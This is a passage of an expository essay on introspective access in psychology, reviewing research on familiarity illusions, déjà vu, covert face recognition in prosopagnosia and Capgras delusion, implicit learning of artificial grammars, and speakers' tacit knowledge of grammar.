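A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower C means greater readiness to say "old". Suppose that without a preview, someone calls 70 per cent of old words and 30 per cent of new words "old". With a preview, the figures are 80 and 42 per cent. Her d′ hardly changes (1.05 and 1.04), but C falls from 0 to −0.32. We can't conclude from this alone that the preview only lowered her standards.

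*Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* (Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler, 2014) reports a shift of this kind with faces. Each test face followed a 33-millisecond preview of the same face, a different face or a scrambled oval. Across all 39 people analysed, the preview had no effect. Among those who were worse at detecting it, C for judgments based on familiarity was 0.53 after a matching preview, compared with 0.70 after a different face and 0.66 after a scrambled one, while d′ for recognition stayed at about 0.75. The evidence that awareness made the difference is modest, because the correlation was reliable when the comparison was with scrambled previews (−.34) but not when it was with different faces (−.23). In a second experiment, a preview of someone else smiling had a similar effect, though few people would consider a stranger's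 smile a reason to believe they had met a different person.

However, a fall in C doesn't show that feelings stayed the same. If a preview made every matching word feel slightly more familiar, whether old or new, the two groups would differ in familiarity as much as before, but more words from both would pass the same standard. The figures would look the same if people had lowered their standards. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, complain that memory researchers too often dismiss such illusions as bias, when the illusions may be the best evidence about the experience of remembering. That dismissal does seem too quick, although the figures don't establish Schwartz and Cleary's reading either.

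Rajaram asked people who said "old" whether they remembered something about seeing the word or just knew they had seen it. Matching previews increased only the "know" answers, which suggests that the previews made words feel more familiar without creating false recollections. But the contrast is less clear when people rate familiarity and recollection on separate scales, as Duke and colleagues acknowledge. People who expect a vivid memory may also want more than a vague feeling. This could be why Gallo, Perlmutter and colleagues (2008), in *Distinctive encoding reduces the Jacoby-Whitehouse illusion*, found a weaker illusion for words studied with pictures.

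Déjà vu avoids much of the objection, because the person feels that she has been here before but knows that she hasn't. Schwartz and Cleary describe experiments by Cleary and others in which people toured scenes in virtual reality, such as a bowling alley, and later toured new ones. Some of the new scenes had the same layout as an earlier one, so a church might have its altar and pews where the bowling alley had its lanes and furniture. When people couldn't recall the earlier scene, they reported déjà vu more often in scenes that shared its layout than in scenes that didn't. The people who had the feeling didn't know that the shared layout had made it more likely.

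Déjà vu can also bring a feeling of knowing what will come next, which is even less reliable. Cleary and Claxton stopped the tour just before a turn and asked which way it would go. When people had déjà vu and couldn't recall the earlier tour, they felt strongly that they knew, but they did no better than chance, even if the earlier tour had followed the same path. Shared layout is only one cause of déjà vu, since people also reported it in scenes that matched nothing they had toured.

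Schwartz and Cleary suggest that the signal that triggers a feeling of familiarity may produce it only indirectly. In the theory they describe, a strong match between a scene and memory turns a person's attention inward to search for the source. She notices that she is searching and finding nothing, and experiences this as familiarity. If so, she has access to her fruitless search but not to the match that started it. This is a hypothesis, and the déjà vu experiments would also fit simpler ones.

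### Recognising a face without knowing it

In the illusions, people feel that something is familiar when it isn't. Some people with brain damage have the reverse problem, most strikingly with faces.

Healthy people usually recognise a friend at once but can say very little about how they did it. If you ask a man how he knows the woman by the door is his sister, he may mention her eyes or her chin, but he couldn't pick her out of a crowd by a list of such features. Because people can't report the steps, psychologists have had to infer them. In Bruce and Young's 1986 model, the visual system first builds a description of the face that doesn't depend on lighting or angle. It compares this with a stored record for each known face, called a face recognition unit. A matching unit activates what later versions call a person identity node, which a voice or a name can also activate. The person then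 seems familiar, and facts about her become available.

People with prosopagnosia can't identify others by their faces, though they can often do so by voice. Bauer tested one such man in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia* (1984), using a lie-detection technique called the guilty knowledge test. In this test, an interrogator reads out several possible details of a crime and checks whether the suspect's body reacts more to the true one. Bauer showed the man well-known faces and read out five names for each. When asked to choose the right name, the man did about as well as if he were guessing. But his skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active, responded most strongly to the right name about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

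De Haan, Young and Newcombe reported another case in 1987 and found signs of recognition in behaviour. Their patient, P.H., had to decide whether a printed name belonged to a politician. He was slower when the face beside the name came from the wrong category, although he couldn't sort the faces into politicians and others when asked to. He also learned true pairings of faces and names more easily than false ones. Psychologists call such effects covert recognition. Not every patient with prosopagnosia shows it, and a patient may show one form but not another.

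The best-documented case is F.E., whom Bobes, Lopera and colleagues (2004) describe in *Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia*. After a head injury in 1983 and two weeks in a coma, he could recognise his wife and children by their voices but not by their faces. Scans showed damage to the fusiform gyrus, the region that responds to faces, on both sides of his brain. He could still tell a face from other things, judge its age and read its expression. In one test he identified one of 50 family photographs.

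Bobes and colleagues showed him 16 relatives and friends, photographed before the accident, among 84 strangers, and asked him to press a key for anyone familiar. In two sessions a year apart, he judged every face unfamiliar. His wife recognised all 16 from the same pictures. Yet electrodes on his scalp picked up an extra wave that started about 0.4 seconds after each face he had known appeared. People who had never met the family showed no such wave, so oddities in the photographs can't have caused it.

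His skin responded as well, though how clearly depends on which faces are included. When the researchers included everyone he had known, the difference from strangers just missed statistical significance. When they then included only the people whose names he had rated as highly familiar, his average response to those faces was 41 per cent of his largest response, compared with 21 per cent for strangers. Among the people he had known, the response was also larger for those who meant more to him.

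F.E. then saw 14 pairs of faces, each made up of a close relative and a stranger, and chose between the two faces on four different grounds. The last column gives the chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin.

| Which face ... | Relative chosen, out of 14 | Chance of this or better |
|---|---|---|
| is someone you can confidently recognise? | 8 | 40% |
| is nicer? | 9 | 21% |
| is more trustworthy? | 10 | 9% |
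| could be an acquaintance? | 12 | 0.6% |

Bobes and colleagues count the last two results as better than chance, but the one for trustworthiness is weak. With so few pairs, the gap between 8 and 12 could also be luck, so the wording of the question may not have mattered. The score of 12 out of 14 is harder to attribute to luck. Afterwards F.E. said that he had been guessing and that none of the faces had felt familiar.

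A healthy person who can't say how she recognises a face can still tell whether it is familiar. F.E. had no feeling of familiarity to report, even though something in him distinguished his family from strangers and he seems to have been able to use it when forced to choose. Normally we know better than anyone else whether a face looks familiar to us, but a technician watching F.E.'s electrodes would have judged better than F.E. whether he had met the person in the picture.

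Something like this can happen without brain damage. In *An electrophysiological signature of unconscious recognition memory*, Voss and Paller had people look at kaleidoscope patterns, sometimes while doing a second task that distracted them. People later recognised the patterns they had seen while distracted more accurately, but less confidently, than those they had seen without the second task. They were markedly accurate even when they said they weren't aware of remembering anything.

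### A weak signal or another route?

One explanation of covert recognition is that the ordinary process still runs, but too weakly to produce a feeling of familiarity. Suppose that a face feels familiar only if it raises the activity of a person identity node to 10. Before a man's brain injury, seeing his wife's face raised her node to 15. Now the node reaches only 4, so she looks like a stranger. But if he then reads her name, the name has to add only 6 points instead of 10, so he recognises it faster. In 1991, Burton and colleagues built a computer model that works roughly like this, with weakened connections between the face recognition units and the identity nodes. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera got similar effects in 1993 by damaging the visual units at the start of their own model.

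The alternative explanation is that the brain processes faces by two routes. Bauer thought that his patient's skin responses came from a pathway to the emotional centres of the brain that bypasses the usual one for recognising faces. Breen, Caine and Coltheart proposed in 2000 that the routes divide only after the face recognition units, with one leading to the person's identity and the other to an emotional response.

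F.E.'s case helps somewhat to decide between them. Damage to early vision should slow recognition, yet his brain response to familiar faces began at about 425 milliseconds, earlier than his wife's, at about 485. This counts against a model like Farah's, but not against weak connections later in processing. His response was also strongest towards the front of the head, while hers was strongest further back, which Bobes and colleagues take as a sign of a separate emotional route. An upside-down face, which he could spot easily, produced a wave with the normal distribution, so the damage hadn't simply distorted his brain waves.

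But his wife had been looking for familiar faces and finding them. When five healthy people looked for upside-down faces instead, with their own relatives' faces among the others, their response to relatives was small, variable and, like F.E.'s, strongest towards the front. It didn't differ reliably from his at any electrode. So the frontal pattern may accompany recognising a face while looking for something else, and isn't necessarily evidence of a special route for recognition without awareness.

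Schweinberger and Burton (2003), in *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, reviewed an earlier experiment with F.E. and one by another group, and agreed with the conclusion drawn from both that covert and ordinary recognition use the same mechanism. They noted that patients show covert recognition only if they can still form a reasonably good description of a face. They made a partial exception for skin responses, because some evidence suggests that these and behavioural signs, such as faster reading of a name, come from partly different mechanisms. This compromise fits the cases best, because a weak signal explains P.H.'s trouble with politicians without a second route, but doesn't explain how the skin response could disappear while recognition stays intact.

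*Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. The patients identified familiar faces normally, but their skin responded no more to those faces than to strangers' faces. The researchers concluded that the brain handles the emotional value of a face separately from the facts about whose face it is.

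The four patients show that a person can recognise a face without the skin response, so recognition can't consist in noticing that response. They are weaker evidence for a second route for recognising faces, because damage to this region reduces skin responses to many kinds of emotional material. Perhaps these patients recognised faces by the ordinary route, and the damage only stopped recognition from activating their sweat glands.

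Introspection doesn't reveal the disputed events to someone with an undamaged brain. A woman who sees a friend across a room thinks "that's Anna" and perhaps feels some warmth. She can't tell whether one process produced both the thought and the warmth or two processes ran side by side.

### Capgras delusion

A woman with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced her husband, even though she agrees that the man looks exactly like him. In 1990, Ellis and Young suggested that her condition is the mirror image of prosopagnosia with covert recognition. On their account, she identifies the face but no longer has her usual emotional response to it, and she explains the difference by supposing that the man is an impostor. In 1997, they and their colleagues tested five patients, whose skin responses were, as this account predicts, no greater for familiar faces than for unfamiliar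 ones.

The delusion might cause the reduced skin response rather than result from it, since a woman who takes her husband for a stranger might react to him as one. F.E.'s case makes this less likely, because his skin responded to relatives he took for strangers.

A bigger difficulty is that the frontal patients also lacked the response, and patients like them don't generally think their relatives are impostors. Coltheart and others have therefore argued that the delusion requires a second fault, which stops the patient from rejecting an idea she would normally find absurd. We also can't infer what she feels from a missing skin response, because nobody notices the sweat glands on their fingers failing to react to a spouse. If a lost response lies behind the delusion, she presumably gets only a sense that something about her husband is wrong. She has no access to the damage that causes this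 sense, and she looks for the cause in him.

### Describing a face

If people know little about how they recognise faces, describing a face might make them worse at recognising it. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing, and suggested that a verbal memory of the face had interfered with a visual memory that words can't capture.

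Later studies often found smaller effects. In 2014, Alogna and many colleagues published a large replication by laboratories in several countries, with two versions of the experiment that differed only in the order of the tasks. When people described the robber straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes before the lineup, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who hadn't described him. When they waited first and described him shortly before the lineup, the difference was 16 points. So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing.

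This is consistent with the idea that people recognise a face by something they can't easily describe, such as how the whole face fits together. If a description captured what recognition relies on, writing one should help, or at least do no harm. But the experiments test what people can say about a face's appearance, which is at most one of the cues used in recognition. They don't test whether anyone can tell how the visual system uses that cue.

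A simpler explanation may also be that people who have just struggled to describe a man become more cautious about picking anyone. Every lineup in the replication included the robber, so its results can't be used to distinguish a cautious witness from one whose memory had suffered. An experimenter would need to include some lineups without him, where caution should prevent mistaken picks but a damaged memory should not.

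## Can someone know that a judgment is right without knowing why?

People learn faces over many years, so nobody can say exactly what a man has learned about his sister's face and compare it with what he can report. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by having people learn something artificial. He used an invented grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which in a string. Here is a small example, much simpler than the ones psychologists use:

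| Where you are | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Write M, go to room 1 | Write V, go to room 2 |
| Room 1 | Write X, stay in room 1 | Write R, go to room 2 |
| Room 2 | Write T, go to room 1 | Write M, stop |

MXXRM is grammatical. The first M leads to room 1, each X stays there, R leads to room 2, and the last M ends the string. MRM, MXRM and VTRM are grammatical too. MXM isn't, because a string can't end in room 1, and VRM isn't, because no R leads out of room 2.

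In a typical experiment, people spend a few minutes looking at or memorising strings such as XMMXRTVM, without knowing that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that there are rules, but not what they are, and asks them to pick out new strings that follow the same rules. With some grammars, people get about 65 per cent right, when guessing would give 50. Reber thought that they had learned the grammar's abstract rules without being aware of it.

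### Judgment knowledge and structural knowledge

A woman who correctly accepts VTRM knows something about the strings she studied, and she knows that VTRM is like them. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, call the first structural knowledge and the second judgment knowledge. The structural knowledge she uses to judge VTRM might be a rule ("an M can start a string"), a memory of a whole string or of a few letters, or just a pattern of connection strengths in her brain.

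Dienes and Scott count knowledge as conscious if the person is aware of having it, an idea they take from the philosopher David Rosenthal. Either sort of knowledge can be conscious or unconscious, which gives three states that feel different to the person:

| State | Is she aware of knowing that VTRM fits? | Is she aware of what she knows about the strings? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No. She might as well toss a coin | No |
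| Intuition | Yes, at least to some degree | No. She has no idea why it fits |
| Following a rule or a memory | Yes | Yes, at least in part. "Lots of them ended in RM" |

Intuition in this sense means knowing that a judgment is right without knowing why. Dienes and Scott's everyday example is a native speaker who knows that a sentence is grammatical but not why.

### Two tests of unconscious knowledge

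Before this work, psychologists mostly relied on two tests based on people's confidence. One of them, the guessing criterion, uses only the answers people call pure guesses. If a woman says she is guessing about 100 strings but reliably gets more than half of them right, she knows something she doesn't realise she knows.

The zero-correlation criterion tests whether a person is more confident when she is right. If her confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, she can't tell when she knows and when she is guessing. Her confidence then has no resolution, in the sense used earlier for feelings of knowing. The two tests can give different results. People typically do better than chance when they say they are guessing, which suggests some unconscious knowledge, but they are also somewhat more confident when they are right, which suggests some conscious knowledge.

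Both tests use only a person's confidence in her judgment, so they measure only judgment knowledge. Suppose a woman is always 90 per cent sure when she is right and 50 per cent sure when she is wrong. Her knowledge is fully conscious by both tests, yet she might be unable to name any letter pair that influenced her. To find out whether she has any access to the grounds of her judgment, we have to ask about them.

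Dienes and Scott asked people, after every judgment, whether it came from a guess, intuition, rules, memory or something they knew before the experiment. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence in the judgment but absolutely no idea why it was right, and "rules" meant that they had a rule they could state if asked.

In their first experiment, 25 people copied out 18 strings, looking at each for five seconds. They then judged 58 test strings twice each. Half of the test strings came from one grammar and half from another. Some people had trained on the first grammar and some on the second, but everyone took the same test. A string that was right for one group was therefore wrong for the other, so a general liking for certain strings couldn't have produced good scores overall.

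People got 64 per cent right after a minute and a half of training. They attributed 81 per cent of their answers to guessing or intuition. Among the 15 people who could be compared, answers attributed to guessing or intuition were 65 per cent correct, and those attributed to rules or memory were 76 per cent correct. People's judgments were more accurate when they knew why, or thought they did, but they also did well without knowing. Even the answers they called guesses were right more often than chance.

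These attributions don't seem to have been arbitrary, because they went with a difference in behaviour. Reber had suggested that conscious knowledge leads people to repeat their mistakes, since someone who believes a false rule will apply it again. People did tend to repeat a mistake more often when they attributed both judgments of a string to rules or memory than when they attributed both to guessing or intuition, but only ten people gave enough answers of both sorts to test this.

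### Searching for rules while saying random numbers

The second experiment, with 80 people, tested the labels in another way. During training, half of the participants tried to memorise the strings and half tried to find the rules. Half of each group also called out random numbers in time with a metronome, which makes it hard to think about anything else. If the labels mean what they seem to, looking for rules should increase how many answers people attribute to conscious knowledge, and calling out numbers should reduce it.

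| Training | Rules (%) | Memory (%) | Guess or intuition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise | 22 | 20 | 56 |
| Memorise, with random numbers | 11 | 26 | 63 |
| Look for rules | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| Look for rules, with random numbers | 15 | 28 | 54 |

Both predictions held, though the effects were modest. Looking for rules raised the share of answers attributed to rules or memory from 40 to 50 per cent. Calling out numbers lowered it from 49 to 40 per cent, and about halved the answers attributed to rules but did not reduce those attributed to memory.

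Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Answers attributed to guessing or intuition were about 60 per cent correct whatever people had done in training. Those attributed to rules or memory were generally more than 70 per cent correct, but only 60 per cent correct among people who had looked for rules while calling out numbers. Neither change in training had a reliable effect on overall accuracy, which was 66 per cent, or on the two confidence tests, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the difference.

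The confidence tests gave mixed results, as they usually do. When people said they were 50 per cent confident, meaning that they were guessing, they were right 57 per cent of the time. Their average confidence was 69 per cent when they were right and 66 per cent when they were wrong, so they had a weak sense of when they knew.

These experiments are good evidence that "I have a rule" and "I just have a feeling" describe different states of mind, but weaker evidence that people correctly identify the basis of a judgment. Participants only had to choose a label, and someone could choose "rules" because she had thought of a plausible rule, even if she had already decided on some other basis. The choice of label also depends on the set-up. In the second experiment, people who only memorised strings attributed 56 per cent of their answers to guessing or intuition, compared with 81 per cent in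 the first, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

### What an intuition rests on

In *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, Scott and Dienes (2008) tested whether someone who has no idea why a string like VTRM seems right is going by how familiar it feels. In each of three experiments, some participants judged whether every test string was grammatical and also rated its familiarity from 0 to 100.

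The researchers also measured how similar each string was to the training strings, for instance by counting how often its pairs and triples of letters had appeared in training. They also compared patterns of repetition, so that MXXRM resembles VTTRV because their letters repeat in the same positions. Together, the measures explained about a fifth of the variation in people's familiarity ratings. Some of the remaining variation may have nothing to do with the grammar, since a string might feel familiar because it contains your initials.

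Familiarity predicted judgments much better. In the three experiments, the average correlation between a person's familiarity ratings and their "yes" answers was .68, .66 and .56. People gave the rating and the answer almost together, so one might have influenced the other. Scott and Dienes ran a separate experiment in which people gave the two in different parts of the session, and the correlation was still .48.

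They propose that people compare each string with the average familiarity of the strings they have seen in the test. Suppose the average is 50. A string that scores 80 gets a confident "yes", and one that scores 20 gets a confident "no". A string that scores 54 also gets a "yes", but the person has no confidence in that answer, because she doesn't yet know whether such a small difference means anything. As she sees more strings, she gets a better idea of the average and starts to trust smaller differences.

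The second experiment, with 160 people, supported this account. People became confident about strings closer to the average as the test went on. The researchers told some participants that they were underconfident and should report even the slightest confidence. These people called only 12 per cent of their answers guesses, compared with 33 per cent for the others, and 48 per cent of their guesses were correct, compared with 56 per cent of the others' guesses. So people could tell their better guesses from their worse ones when pressed. An earlier, weaker version of this instruction had made no difference to accuracy, which Dienes and Scott had cited as a sign that such knowledge is hard to become aware of.

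In the third experiment, Scott and Dienes let people choose "familiarity" as the source of a judgment, and replaced "guess" with "random selection". They also told people to rate their confidence separately from the source. People chose familiarity most often, for a third of all answers. When they had no confidence in a judgment, they still attributed it to something other than random selection 61 per cent of the time. Only 51 per cent of the answers they attributed to random selection were correct.

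The guessing criterion is weak evidence that people know nothing about the basis of a judgment. Someone may notice that VTRM feels familiar, say "yes" for that reason, and have no confidence because she doesn't think familiarity is reliable. She doesn't know that she knows the answer, but she can say what she based it on. The evidence from guesses is also inconsistent. In Scott and Dienes's first experiment, the guesses of people who had only looked at the training strings were no better than chance.

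The woman with the familiar string still lacks access to much of the process. She has a cue, the feeling of familiarity, but may not know which letters caused it. Ease of reading makes words seem familiar in other experiments, but it doesn't appear to be the cause here. Scott and Dienes found elsewhere that it had only a small effect on familiarity and was unrelated to whether a string was grammatical. Some evidence also suggested that familiarity could influence judgments without people noticing. Among 24 people who attributed some answers to random selection, higher familiarity still made a "yes" more likely.

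When people had looked for rules in training and said that a judgment came from rules or memory, they were often better at picking out grammatical strings than their familiarity ratings alone would predict. There was hardly any sign of this extra knowledge without a deliberate search for rules.

### Can people report fragments of the grammar?

The psychologist Don Dulany and his colleagues thought that Reber had been looking for the wrong knowledge. In an experiment with 50 learners and 15 controls, they asked people to report the basis of each judgment as they made it (Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, 1984, *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*). People reported many small, often imperfect rules. In the grammar above, such a rule might be "strings that end in RM are fine". This rule correctly accepts MXRM and VTRM, wrongly accepts VRM, and doesn't cover VM, which is also grammatical. Someone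 with a few rules like this would do better than chance without knowing anything about rooms.

The rules people reported predicted their judgments so well that unconscious knowledge was not needed to explain any significant part of their performance. Dulany and colleagues concluded that people had used their own conscious rules, which happened to match much of the real grammar.

Reber and two colleagues objected in 1985 that unconscious knowledge might have influenced the reports as well as the judgments. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985), in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, answered that if people had merely guessed at justifications, the rules they reported would match their judgments so well only about once in 10 billion experiments. That seems a good answer to the idea that the justifications were random guesses, but it doesn't seem to rule out that the same feeling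 of familiarity guided both the judgments and the reports. Suppose a woman accepts VTRM because it feels familiar, then looks for the part that feels most familiar and reports "RM". Her report would match her judgment even though the rule played no part in her judgment.

Knowledge of letter pairs may explain most of what people learn. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, showed some people whole strings and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups made similar judgments afterwards, although those who saw only pairs can't have worked out the structure of whole strings.

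Perruchet and Pacteau also tested strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order. In the small grammar, MRMXRM is such a string. Every pair in it occurs in MRM or MXRM, but a string should stop after RM. A person who knew only the pairs would accept it. People were much worse at rejecting such strings than at rejecting strings with illegal pairs, such as VRM. They also recognised the pairs they had studied. Only three of the 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any new one.

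The best evidence that people learn more than fragments comes from experiments that change the letters. If you learn MXXRM and then have to judge strings made of different letters, remembering XX or RM won't help directly. Altmann and colleagues trained people on letter strings, then tested them on sequences of musical tones that followed the same grammar. The training improved their judgments by about five percentage points. So people had learned something abstract, though it could be as simple as the first two symbols never being the same. The repetition patterns that affected familiarity in Scott and Dienes's experiments would also stay the same if the letters changed.

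Knowledge of fragments isn't necessarily conscious. Dienes and Scott deliberately leave open what structural knowledge consists of, and a person might be sensitive to RM without being able to say so. Even someone who remembers RM may not know that it made VTRM look right.

### Asking the right question

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for showing that people have learned something unconsciously. The experimenter must ask about the knowledge that actually affected their performance (the information criterion), and the question must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion).

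If people were using letter pairs, their inability to describe the rooms when asked proves little. Asking "What rules did you notice?" is also a poor test, since people get no reminders of what they saw. In a 1978 study by Reber and Allen, people gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgments, and mentioned letter pairs most often. The other 1,179 may have been guesses, or may have rested on things that people could have recognised but couldn't put into words on request.

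This also affects how we interpret an experiment by Mathews and colleagues, who interrupted people during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to pick out the grammatical strings. Other people who later followed these instructions did worse than the people who had given them. The instructors evidently knew more than they had said, but Shanks and St. John argue that better prompts might have helped the instructors remember more.

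A test with better prompts gives people the start of a string, such as VXT, and asks which letters could come next. In *Implicit and explicit knowledge bases in artificial grammar learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) found that this test revealed more knowledge than free descriptions did. Shanks and St. John report that it was even more sensitive than the usual grammaticality judgments. They argue that if the test measures conscious knowledge, there is no need to suppose that people have any unconscious knowledge of the grammar.

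But a person can choose the right letter because it feels right. Dienes and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear whether a test that makes people choose an answer measures conscious or unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John accept that their assumption "may well be incorrect", though they think unconscious influence on the test is unlikely because people have time to reflect. They add that if we reject every such test and rely on free descriptions, we can never be sure the descriptions are complete.

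I think the distinction between judgment knowledge and structural knowledge helps here. Deciding that M can follow VXT is itself a judgment about a shorter string. If a woman gets it right and knows she is right, she has conscious judgment knowledge about VXTM, but she may still have no idea why M seems better than R. A good score on this test is therefore good evidence that she can tell which letters fit, but poor evidence that she has access to her reasons.

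Asking about the source after each judgment, as Dienes and Scott did, avoids some of these problems. People don't have to remember their reasons later, and they can report using a rule without describing it. But the list of options must include the right one. Before Scott and Dienes added "familiarity", people who used it had to choose another option.

### Choosing the unaware cases afterwards

After an experiment, many researchers pick out the people or answers that showed no awareness and check whether performance was still better than chance. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that, for statistical reasons, this can make conscious knowledge look unconscious.

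He simulated 200 people, each with an amount of knowledge S that averaged 1, where 0 means no knowledge. The same knowledge determined their performance and their score on a test of awareness:

performance = 100 × S + 30 × e₁

awareness = 0.3 × S + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are random errors that average zero. By design, these people have no separate store of unconscious knowledge. Their performance averaged 101. When Shanks selected only those who scored zero or less on the awareness test, their performance still averaged 64, far above the chance level of zero.

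This happens because the awareness test is so unreliable. Many people with a good deal of knowledge score below zero through bad luck, so a group chosen for low scores includes them. Their bad luck doesn't affect the performance test, so they do well on it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the most extreme case, an experimenter who "measured" awareness by tossing a coin would classify half of the participants as unaware, and they would perform as well as the rest.

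Shanks's main examples come from conditioning and from perception of briefly shown stimuli, but he makes the same point about selecting individual answers, which is what the guessing criterion does. If people sometimes say "50 per cent" when they have a conscious reason for their answer, those answers could raise the score for guesses above chance.

Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) ran their own simulations in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* and argued that Shanks had overestimated the size of the effect. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* (2022) is a reply to them. Shanks also simulated a group in which half of the people really were unaware, and found that selecting low scorers gave the same sort of result. He argues that the method can't distinguish the two situations, and doesn't claim to have shown that unconscious knowledge doesn't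 exist.

The zero-correlation criterion uses all of a person's answers, so it doesn't have this problem. But it relies on finding no link between confidence and accuracy, and a small experiment can easily miss a weak link. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, confidence in answers labelled "guess" was half a percentage point higher when the answers were right. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 1.7 points.

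We can roughly estimate how much mislabelling would explain Dienes and Scott's results. In their first experiment, answers attributed to rules or memory were 76 per cent correct. Suppose that some of the answers given with 50 per cent confidence in the second experiment really came from rules or memory and were equally accurate, while the rest were pure guesses. About 27 in every 100 of these answers would have to be mislabelled to give the observed score of 57 per cent. That is a lot, but it is conceivable with a vague scale and bored participants.

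The same explanation works less well for guesses and intuitions together. It could account for their 65 per cent accuracy in the first experiment only if about 58 in every 100 of those answers were mislabelled. Since people put 81 per cent of all their answers in these categories, nearly half of all answers would have come from rules or memory, more than twice as many as people attributed to those sources. A sceptic could still say that people often had a faint memory of a letter pair and didn't think it worth mentioning. To test that, an experimenter would need to ask about particular letter pairs straight after each intuition, then change those pairs to see whether the judgment changed.

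## Do intuitions about sentences give speakers access to the rules of their grammar?

Unlike people who have just studied an artificial grammar, native speakers have had years of practice with their language, and many of their judgments about sentences are instant and confident. Anyone who speaks English can tell that "I may have been there" is fine and "I may been have there" is not. Linguists call these instant judgments linguistic intuitions. Few English speakers could state the rules for ordering auxiliary verbs.

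Generative grammar, the approach to linguistics that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, tries to explain this ability. A generative grammar is a set of explicit rules that should produce every possible sentence of a language, with its structure, and nothing else. On Chomsky's view, competent speakers have such a grammar in their minds and use it whenever they speak or listen. Their knowledge of it is tacit, which means that they use the rules without being able to state them, so linguists have to work out the rules slowly from evidence.

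How literally to take "know" is controversial. The philosopher Michael Devitt, in his chapter of *Epistemology of Language* (Barber, 2003), takes Chomsky to mean that the mind contains representations of the rules. But he describes a weaker possibility, that the rules are built into the mind as the rules of arithmetic are built into a mechanical calculator, which adds correctly but contains no representation of them. Pietroski, in *Think of the Children*, denies that Chomsky's theories ever included the claim that the mind represents the rules. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, agrees with Devitt that speakers don't know the rules as a set of facts, but thinks we must still credit speakers with knowing which strings of words are grammatical and what they mean.

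Linguists rely on intuitions partly because recordings of speech don't show what people can't say. Pietroski's examples include "The doctor called the lawyer from Texas". This can mean that the lawyer is from Texas or that the call came from there. It can't mean that the doctor is from Texas, although that would be a sensible thing to say. You could listen to people use such sentences for a long time without learning that a meaning was missing, but you can find out in a few seconds by asking someone.

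### Who is "himself"?

In "John seems to Bill to want to help himself", English speakers take "himself" to be John. They do so at once, even though Bill is the nearer name. Pietroski gives a set of sentences that shows how complicated the pattern is:

| Sentence | Who would get a bath? |
|---|---|
| Pat wants Chris to bathe herself | Chris |
| Pat wants to feed Chris and bathe herself | Pat |
| Pat wants Chris to bathe her | Pat or someone else, but not Chris |
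| Pat wants to feed Chris and bathe her | Chris or someone else, but not Pat |

The second sentence rules out the idea that "herself" simply refers to the nearest name, and the first rules out the idea that it simply refers to the subject of the whole sentence. Linguists explain the pattern roughly as follows. "Herself" must refer to someone mentioned within its own clause, and "her" must not refer to the subject of its own clause. In the second and fourth sentences, "bathe" has an unpronounced subject, which stands for Pat. In the sentence about John and Bill, "help" also has an unpronounced subject. It stands for John, since he is the one who seems to want something, so "himself" refers to John too.

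Chomsky pointed out that "them" can't refer to the men in "The men expected to see them", but can in "I wonder who the men expected to see them", because someone else would be doing the seeing. He wrote in 1986 that speakers have unconscious knowledge of the principles behind such facts, and that their conscious judgments follow "by computations similar to straight deduction".

Someone who thinks about the table may notice that "herself" always refers to whoever does the bathing. She has found part of the rule by comparing her verdicts on several sentences, which a friend with the same list of verdicts could also have done. Her version is also wrong. "Mary told Pat about herself" can mean that Mary told Pat about Pat, even though Mary did the telling. To discover this, she has to think of the new sentence and see how she understands it. She is doing what a linguist does, with the advantage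 that her evidence is always available.

### Rules that don't mix with beliefs

Stich (1978) argues in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is very different from her beliefs. Suppose we teach a man to use the word "grammatical" by giving him examples. When we ask about a new sentence, he says that it is grammatical, and presumably believes it, but he can't say how he reached this judgment. Stich calls the states that store grammatical information "subdoxastic", meaning that they help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs.

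He thinks they differ from beliefs in two ways. First, people can normally report what they believe, but they don't recognise a rule of their grammar when they hear it stated. If they did, he remarks, writing a grammar would be much less work.

The second is that beliefs combine freely with one another, while subdoxastic states are largely cut off from them. Let r be a rule of English, and suppose you believe that if r is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe r because you read it in a textbook, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if r is merely stored in your language system, you won't draw that conclusion, even though the system uses r every time you hear a sentence. Similarly, a linguist could publish a theory that is inconsistent with a rule stored in her own language system, and having the rule stored there would not help her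 notice the mistake.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that such states are beliefs, because the mind uses them as premises in inferences. Stich replies that inferences may also connect states that aren't beliefs. If so, Chomsky could be right that something like deduction leads from the rules to the speaker's verdict, even though the speaker has no access to the premises.

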